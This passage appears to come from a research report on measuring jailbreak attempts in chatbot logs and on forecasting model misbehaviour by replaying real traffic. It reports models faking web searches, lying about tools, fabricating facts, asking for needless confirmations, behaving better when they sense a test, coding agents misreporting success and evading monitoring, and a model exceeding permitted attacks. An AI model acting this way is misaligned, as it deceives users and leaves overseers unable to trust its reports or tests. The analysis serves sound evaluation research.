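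Even a rule based only on the user's messages can confuse cause and effect, because people get angry when a chatbot works badly. BlenderBot's replies in adversarial conversations were also more often nonsensical (7.6% against 5.3%) and off topic (3.2% against 1.7%). Some users may have turned hostile because the bot was talking nonsense. Some of the off-topic replies may have been the safeguard's stock changes of subject, which would partly explain the higher rate.

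Researchers can reduce both problems by classifying each conversation from the user's first few messages and measuring the bot's failures only in the messages that follow. This would miss users who turn hostile later, so researchers should report those users separately.

### Giving different models the same hostile conversations

Researchers can test models more fairly by replaying the same logged conversations to each one. Xu and colleagues did this with smaller versions of BlenderBot, using conversations at four levels of difficulty. These ranged from conversations with no flagged messages to ones where at least 5% of messages were flagged and the bot's original reply was poor.

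| Version | Quality score | Safe replies, easiest level | Safe replies, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Also trained to give one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also trained with varied stock replies, and on when not to use them | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on good and bad replies improved average quality but made the model slightly less safe in the most hostile conversations, which a company that looked only at the average would have missed. Training on a single stock reply then made the model safe with hostile users, but it gave the same reply in harmless conversations, which made it nearly useless to everyone else. Varied stock replies that mentioned the topic brought the quality score back up to 87.7%, and adding examples of when not to give them raised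 it to 90.4%.

The near-perfect safety scores are probably too high, because the classifier that graded the replies had also picked the unsafe examples for training. The replayed users also couldn't react to the new replies, whereas a real attacker who got a stock reply would try something else.

Comparing models in a log can mislead badly unless the models are also given the same conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the free Chatbot Arena website, where people could talk to 25 models without registering. The researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged any of the user's messages, and as a success if it flagged any of the model's replies. They also gave several models the same 50 jailbreak conversations.

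| Model | Conversations with an attempt | Successes per 100 attempts in the log | Success on the same 50 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.3% | 54 | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 2.8% | 6 | 16% |
| Claude-2 | 3.5% | 23 | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 30 | 34% |
| Vicuna-33B | 22.8% | 95 | Not tested |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did equally well when given the same 50 jailbreaks, although GPT-4 seems much safer in the log. Fifty is a small number, but the contrast suggests that people were asking the two models for different things.

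The share of attempts varied tenfold between models on the same website in the same few months. Visitors could choose a model, and most of the flagged conversations with Vicuna-33B were sexual, so people who wanted erotic writing may have chosen the model that would produce it. A few users running scripts could also explain some of the total, because Zheng and colleagues found many near-identical prompts that looked like batch submissions and did not remove duplicates from these counts.

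If attackers do choose the most permissive model, a model's share of hostile users depends partly on its own defences. A company that tightens its safeguards may lose hostile users to a competitor. Its failure rate would then fall both because its safeguards are stronger and because fewer users are attacking it. The competitor's failure rate would rise even if its model stayed the same.

### Toxic language as a stand-in for intent

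*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) is the largest attempt to count jailbreaks in logs. It covers 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, including the million from Zheng and colleagues and almost another million from WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT. Software scored the toxicity of each side of every conversation from 0 to 1.

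Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and as a successful jailbreak if the model's side was toxic too. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones, together about 5% of all conversations, and the rest counted as normal. They ignored the user's intent because it is hard to measure reliably and because the harm comes from the content.

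That is a reasonable way to study toxic content, but 5% is not an estimate of how many people attack chatbots, because the rule also counts people who use toxic language for innocent reasons. A novelist writing a villain's threats, a teenager asking how to answer an abusive message, and an office worker cursing at a chatbot over a mistake could all score above 0.5. Much of the toxic text also isn't aggressive. In *WildChat* (2024), 88.5% of the user messages that a moderation filter flagged as toxic were sexual.

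The rule also misses polite attackers. Someone who asks for help with a poison in the language of a chemistry textbook would get a low toxicity score. If the model answered in the same tone, the conversation would count as normal despite being a successful and dangerous attack. Standard detectors can also miss toxicity that is present. *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of 10,166 labelled examples from real conversations, showed that detectors trained on other kinds of text do badly on chatbot users' prompts.

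These errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose 2% of conversations are attacks, and toxic language appears in half the attacks and 4% of the other conversations. The rule would flag 1% + 3.92%, or 4.92%, of all conversations. If instead 8% are attacks, and toxic language appears in half of them and 1% of the other conversations, the rule would flag 4% + 0.92%, which is again 4.92%. A measured share of about 5% fits both cases, although the second has four times as many attacks.

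The source of a conversation is also a poor guide to intent. Two of the six collections came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, and another from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their "wildest" ChatGPT conversations. Creo and colleagues read samples from all three and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. People were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system, perhaps in preparation for an attack. A researcher who labelled every conversation from a hacking contest as adversarial would count ordinary questions as attacks and underestimate the attack success rate.

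This manual check covered the collections as a whole, not specifically the conversations with high toxicity scores, so it doesn't show how many of the 110,229 supposed jailbreaks were real.

That gap matters for the study's main conclusion, that jailbreaks are no more complex than normal conversations. Creo and colleagues compared the two on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how far software could compress the text, and found negligible differences on almost all of them. But mislabelling makes two groups look more alike. If only 30% of the supposed jailbreaks were real and the rest resembled ordinary chat, the measured difference in averages would be about 30% of the true one. The most elaborate attacks may also be the least likely to contain toxic words.

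Many of the jailbreaks in *WildChat* were exact copies of prompts circulating online, which independently supports the idea that most jailbreaks take little skill. One prompt appeared 408 times but came from only 56 users, so counting conversations instead of people would make it look about seven times as popular.

### What Anthropic found in 700,000 conversations

Researchers can now use language models to analyze the meaning of logs, not just to find offensive words. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's models to study the values that its chatbot Claude expressed, such as "transparency" or "harm prevention". They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 18 and 25 February 2025. They then used a model to remove conversations that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210.

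For each remaining conversation, a Claude model listed the values that each side expressed and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations during the analysis, and the system discarded any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations. When people checked a sample of the extracted values, they agreed with 98.8% of them.

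Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of the 308,210 conversations, or about 9,200. This typically happened when people seemed to want something that broke Anthropic's rules, such as hacking techniques. These users expressed values such as "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism".

The 3.0% measures Claude's reaction, so it is not a reliable estimate of hostile use. "Strong resistance" included refusals, so the figure would count benign users whose requests Claude wrongly refused and miss attackers who got Claude to comply. The sample also leaves out many of the conversations that would matter most. For example, the filter for subjective conversations could easily have removed a request for the steps in making a weapon, because that request has a factual answer.

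Huang and colleagues came closest to identifying successful attacks when they looked for values that Claude should not express. They found a few, including "dominance", "amorality" and "sexual exploitation". Each appeared in less than 0.16% of cases and most in about 0.01%, which would be around 31 conversations in this sample. These values clustered around particular tasks, and the researchers passed the possible jailbreaks to Anthropic's safety teams.

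The 0.01% is not a jailbreak rate, because they did not count the jailbreaks. A jailbroken model that calmly explains how to break into a computer may express no value worse than "thoroughness", so the method could miss it. The privacy rule would also hide an attack that only one or two people had discovered. The method is therefore better at finding clusters of misuse to investigate than at measuring how much misuse there is. Study designers can still use the clusters to decide which attacks to test.

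### Why the estimates range from 0.05% to 47%

The table lists these estimates alongside two from earlier sections, one from Grosse and Ebert's UK survey and one from the weapons classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Anthropic's traffic.

| Source | What it counts | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 1% threshold | More than 1% of messages flagged | Conversations | 47% |
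| Xu and colleagues, 5% threshold | More than 5% of messages flagged | Conversations | 26% |
| Grosse and Ebert | Has tried to get something the chatbot refused | Weekly users | 25% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Any message flagged, from either side | Conversations | 5.4% |
| Creo and colleagues | Toxic language from the user | Conversations | 5.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Strong resistance from Claude | Subjective conversations | 3.0% |
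| Cunningham and colleagues | Refusal by the final weapons classifier | Queries | 0.05% |

The largest estimate is almost a thousand times the smallest, mainly because the sources count different things. Rude messages are common, while requests that trigger a weapons classifier are rare, and some of those requests come from students and researchers. The two estimates near 5% are not independent, because 45% of the conversations that Creo and colleagues analysed came from the data that Zheng and colleagues released.

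Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from whether they count people or conversations. A quarter of weekly chatbot users may have tried at least once to get round a refusal, but someone who did so once in a year of daily use would contribute one such conversation in several hundred. Xu and colleagues write that about 30% of participants were adversarial, but their figures count conversations. If hostile people came back more often than friendly ones, their share of participants was smaller than that.

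Novelty probably raised the BlenderBot figures. Meta AI had collected 70,000 conversations within days of the launch, so early visitors must account for much of a log that ends in November. A company with a new product could measure the share of hostile use each week and base long-term forecasts on the level where it stabilizes. It should still keep the launch figure, because its safeguards will also have to work during the launch.

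How people get access also affects how many are hostile. An attacker on a free site with no registration has no account to lose and can return after any ban. Paying customers have given their card details and usually have work to do. Huang and colleagues sampled both free and paying users of Claude.ai, but not companies that build Claude into their own products, whose mix of users could be very different. Page design can also encourage good behavior. Xu and colleagues note that most players behaved well in an earlier Meta game that asked them to play a character and scored them on how well they played it.

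Finally, public logs contain only what people allowed researchers to publish. BlenderBot's users could withhold a conversation by changing a setting that was always on the screen. A person planning a crime would presumably do so, while someone who had made the bot say something ridiculous might be happy to share it. Chats that people post themselves are even more selective, so the Korean chats that Choi and colleagues collected can't be used to estimate how common curious users are. Public logs probably overrepresent jokers and underrepresent criminals, by amounts that nobody can calculate from the logs alone.

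A company with its own logs can make a better estimate than any of these. It can draw a random sample of users and have trained people read a month of each user's conversations, with privacy protections. The readers would see only the user's messages and label each conversation as benign, curious, adversarial or unclear. The "unclear" label is important because forcing a choice would hide the uncertainty. If 1% of conversations were plainly adversarial and another 2% unclear, the adversarial share would be somewhere between 1% and 3%.

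## Forecasting misbehaviour from ordinary traffic instead of hostile prompts

A company can use logs of an old model to test a new one. It takes real conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. The sample keeps whatever mix of benign, curious and adversarial users the logs contain, so the company doesn't have to estimate their shares or hire people to play them.

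### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, giving each message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade the replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
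5. After release, grade the new model's real replies with the same instructions and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing web search results.

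The sample excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI employees, software that calls the models directly, and people who had opted out of having their data used to improve models. Like the public logs, it probably contains too few careful attackers, because they could opt out or use a Temporary Chat.

The check after release can't show how much this matters, because it used traffic with the same gaps. It also used the same grader, so any failure the grader can't detect is missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the forecast still looks accurate.

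### Ordinary conversations compared with prompts chosen for failure

OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In its documentation for GPT-5.2, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.1 failed on 29.4% of the harassment prompts, but the grader found harassment in only 0.07% of its replies in production, a rate about 400 times lower. For sexual content, it was about 125 times lower, so a company can't convert one rate into the other by dividing by a fixed number.

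Hard prompts were less reliable than deployment simulation at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on the nine kinds of forbidden content that the prompt set covers, across three changes of model. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

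Failure rates on hard prompts can rise while failures in real use fall. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crime) rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts. In real use it fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast a fall from 26 to 14.

The comparison rests on less evidence than the percentages suggest, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, two on violent wrongdoing and three on extremism. No model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the method using hard prompts predicted no change in all three cases, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong.

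A company also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes that may be mostly noise, the simulation got the direction right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times. Someone deciding whether to release a model would find it more useful to know how often large forecast changes turn out to be in the right direction. By the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least a factor of 1.5 about a dozen times, and the direction was right in all but two cases.

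The hard prompts also come from real users, so they differ from the simulation mainly in how OpenAI chose them. A set built from an old model's failures can show whether a new model repeats those failures, but it poorly predicts the new model's other mistakes. The same problem affects a user study that recruits only attackers or reuses the attacks that beat the last version.

Sampling ordinary traffic can also reveal failures that an attacker would never look for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". Their automated search of simulated replies would have found this behaviour before release. This is limited evidence that the search would catch others, because it is a single case, fairly common and found in hindsight. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*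 (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, and calculator hacking fits that argument.

### Forecasting the rate itself

Weighting needs actual rates, not just direction. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in each of three models), the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

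The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that captures these large differences will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

Forecasting "no change" is therefore a serious alternative to the simulation, and Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (p = 0.66, where a value near zero would have favoured the simulation). The table gives the rates of six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

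| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the "no change" rule missed. But it also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. A few such cases determine the average result. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, and without lying about tools, the simulation would have done much worse.

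The simulation did better when rates changed more, which is when a forecast is most needed. It beat a forecast of "no change" on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine steadier ones. Averaging the simulation's forecast with the old rate might work better than either alone, although the paper doesn't test this.

The simulation was more accurate than estimates from the hard prompts on six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047), but this comparison has weaknesses. Williams and colleagues estimated real rates from hard-prompt scores by fitting a line through only three earlier models, and they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the real rates. The forecasts they registered before release did not clearly beat the hard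 prompts (p = 0.13) or a forecast of no change (p = 0.64).

### Changed users or an unrealistic test

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real ones. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 regenerate its replies in conversations from its own deployment. The model and the traffic matched real use, so any remaining difference came from the test environment. They measured the effect of changed traffic by comparing these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment.

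The errors multiply, and they can partly cancel. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's gives 15. The simulated environment cut the rate to a third, the older traffic raised it by half, and the resulting forecast is half the true rate. A company that checked only the forecast would think its simulation was more realistic than it was.

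For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate replies differed from the live product's. They have since fixed this.

Tool calls are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. The new model also can't safely act on live systems before anyone knows how it behaves. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitator could consult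 the original session, the code and records of past tool use, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging for reusing an old user mix, but it was measured on similar models in the same product a few months apart. The check on GPT-5.4 also began a week after release. Curious users are probably most active in the first days, as they were with BlenderBot 3, so the study can't show how well old traffic predicts misbehaviour at launch.

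The rate of the median behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a long history.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Old conversations are also less likely than invented ones to trigger evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that someone is testing it. If the model behaves better as a result, the test makes it look safer than it is.

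Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to recognise most of the traditional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so they also searched the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It wrote that it was in an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures.

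A model may even be slightly less likely to suspect a test in a simulated conversation than in a real one. In an online discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked what makes a model suspect a test. The reply was tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it. A simulation without realistic tools has fewer such surprises.

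The false alarms in real traffic matter most for a user study. They came largely from people who were informally testing what the model could do or who wanted help with schoolwork. Many of the testers were presumably curious users, and their messages looked enough like an evaluation to trigger the detector. In a study with only attackers, nearly every participant is testing the model in some way. The model may therefore recognise a test far more often than it would with customers, and the failure rate would then reflect better behaviour than the model shows when it doesn't detect a test.

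The size of this effect is unknown because Williams and colleagues did not run the detector on conversations with human red teamers. It may matter less for estimating real attacks, since a real attacker's messages might also look like a test. The greater risk is in applying the results to ordinary users. A study can check for this problem by running a detector on every transcript and separately reporting the share labelled as tests for benign, curious and adversarial participants. If the benign group's share is far above that of real traffic, the tasks are probably too artificial.

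According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), awareness of being tested "has already influenced the results" of alignment tests. It can also make a good result hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% when it reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly for this reason and partly because it had only three days for testing. The news site Transformer reports that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate of test awareness may be higher.

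Astra's results differed widely between a purpose-built test and simulated ordinary work. In the purpose-built test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding sessions, Astra's more serious misbehaviour was about half as common as Sol's. This was a clear improvement, but a company that saw only the purpose-built test would have expected the problem to vanish. The two tests cover different behaviour, so evaluation awareness may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both a deployment simulation and tests with Challenging Prompts.

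### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study because the conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat collection as a substitute. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data.

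This is surprisingly good, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with much weaker models. Predictions from WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The data can therefore give an outsider a rough idea of which failures are common, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models.

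A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't see it either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A companion study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

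WildChat's users differ from today's. They agreed to publish their conversations, about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for behaviours that arise mainly when models use tools or carry out long tasks, by one measure 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. The size of that gap must depend heavily on the measure, since the average error over all eight misaligned behaviours was only a factor of 3.6.

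Companies can't share their customers' conversations, but a public collection allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that carries over to serious situations, or that Petri's scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, neither ranking shows much about rare, dangerous behaviour. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

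Outsiders have begun to directly measure how coding agents behave in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset and from the internal work of Transluce, a research organisation. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. Recent sessions like these could supply the conversations that WildChat lacks.

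### Rare failures and new attacks

Uniform sampling is poor at finding very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Yet the same failure would occur about a hundred times in a service with a billion conversations. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

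Attackers create a different problem, because old traffic contains only the attacks that people tried on the old model. If the new model can browse the web or control a computer and the old one couldn't, the old traffic won't include attacks that exploit those abilities. Someone may also invent a jailbreak the week after release, as in the earlier example of Model B. More conversations from before the release wouldn't reveal either danger.

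The method also stops after one reply, so the attacker can't react to the new model, as in the BlenderBot replays. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That probably holds for traffic as a whole, most of which is benign, but the finding is weak evidence about persistent attackers. Salmani and Lewis found that such attackers' success can rise steeply over a long conversation.

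The old model's replies earlier in each conversation may also distort the result. If it refused an attacker three times, the new model may simply continue the pattern, and if it complied, the new model starts from a concession it might never have made. A study could check for this by comparing attacks in the first message of a conversation with attacks that come later.

The published results don't separate user types. A rate of 11 in 100,000 for helping with non-violent crime could come mostly from adversarial users who tricked the model or from benign users who worded their questions badly, and these problems would need different fixes. The company could sort the sampled conversations by the user's apparent intent before replaying them, which would give a separate failure rate for each group from the same data. Some of the intent labels would be wrong, however, and this would introduce errors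 into those rates.

For rare failures, Williams and colleagues propose oversampling the riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as in a stratified user study. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and a classifier can pick out a risky 0.1% of traffic that contains half of these failures. The failure rate within that slice is one in 20,000, so half a million replays from that slice would produce about 25 failures.

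OpenAI describes a related tool, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. But half the failures in the example lie outside the slice, and replaying another half a million conversations from the rest of the traffic would almost certainly find none of them. The company would then report about half the true rate, and it couldn't tell from the 25 failures it found that it had missed any. Random sampling from outside the slice can still put an upper limit on the rate of missed failures. Finding none in half a million replays would rule out a rate much above one in 170,000, but that limit is still about 60 times the true total rate.
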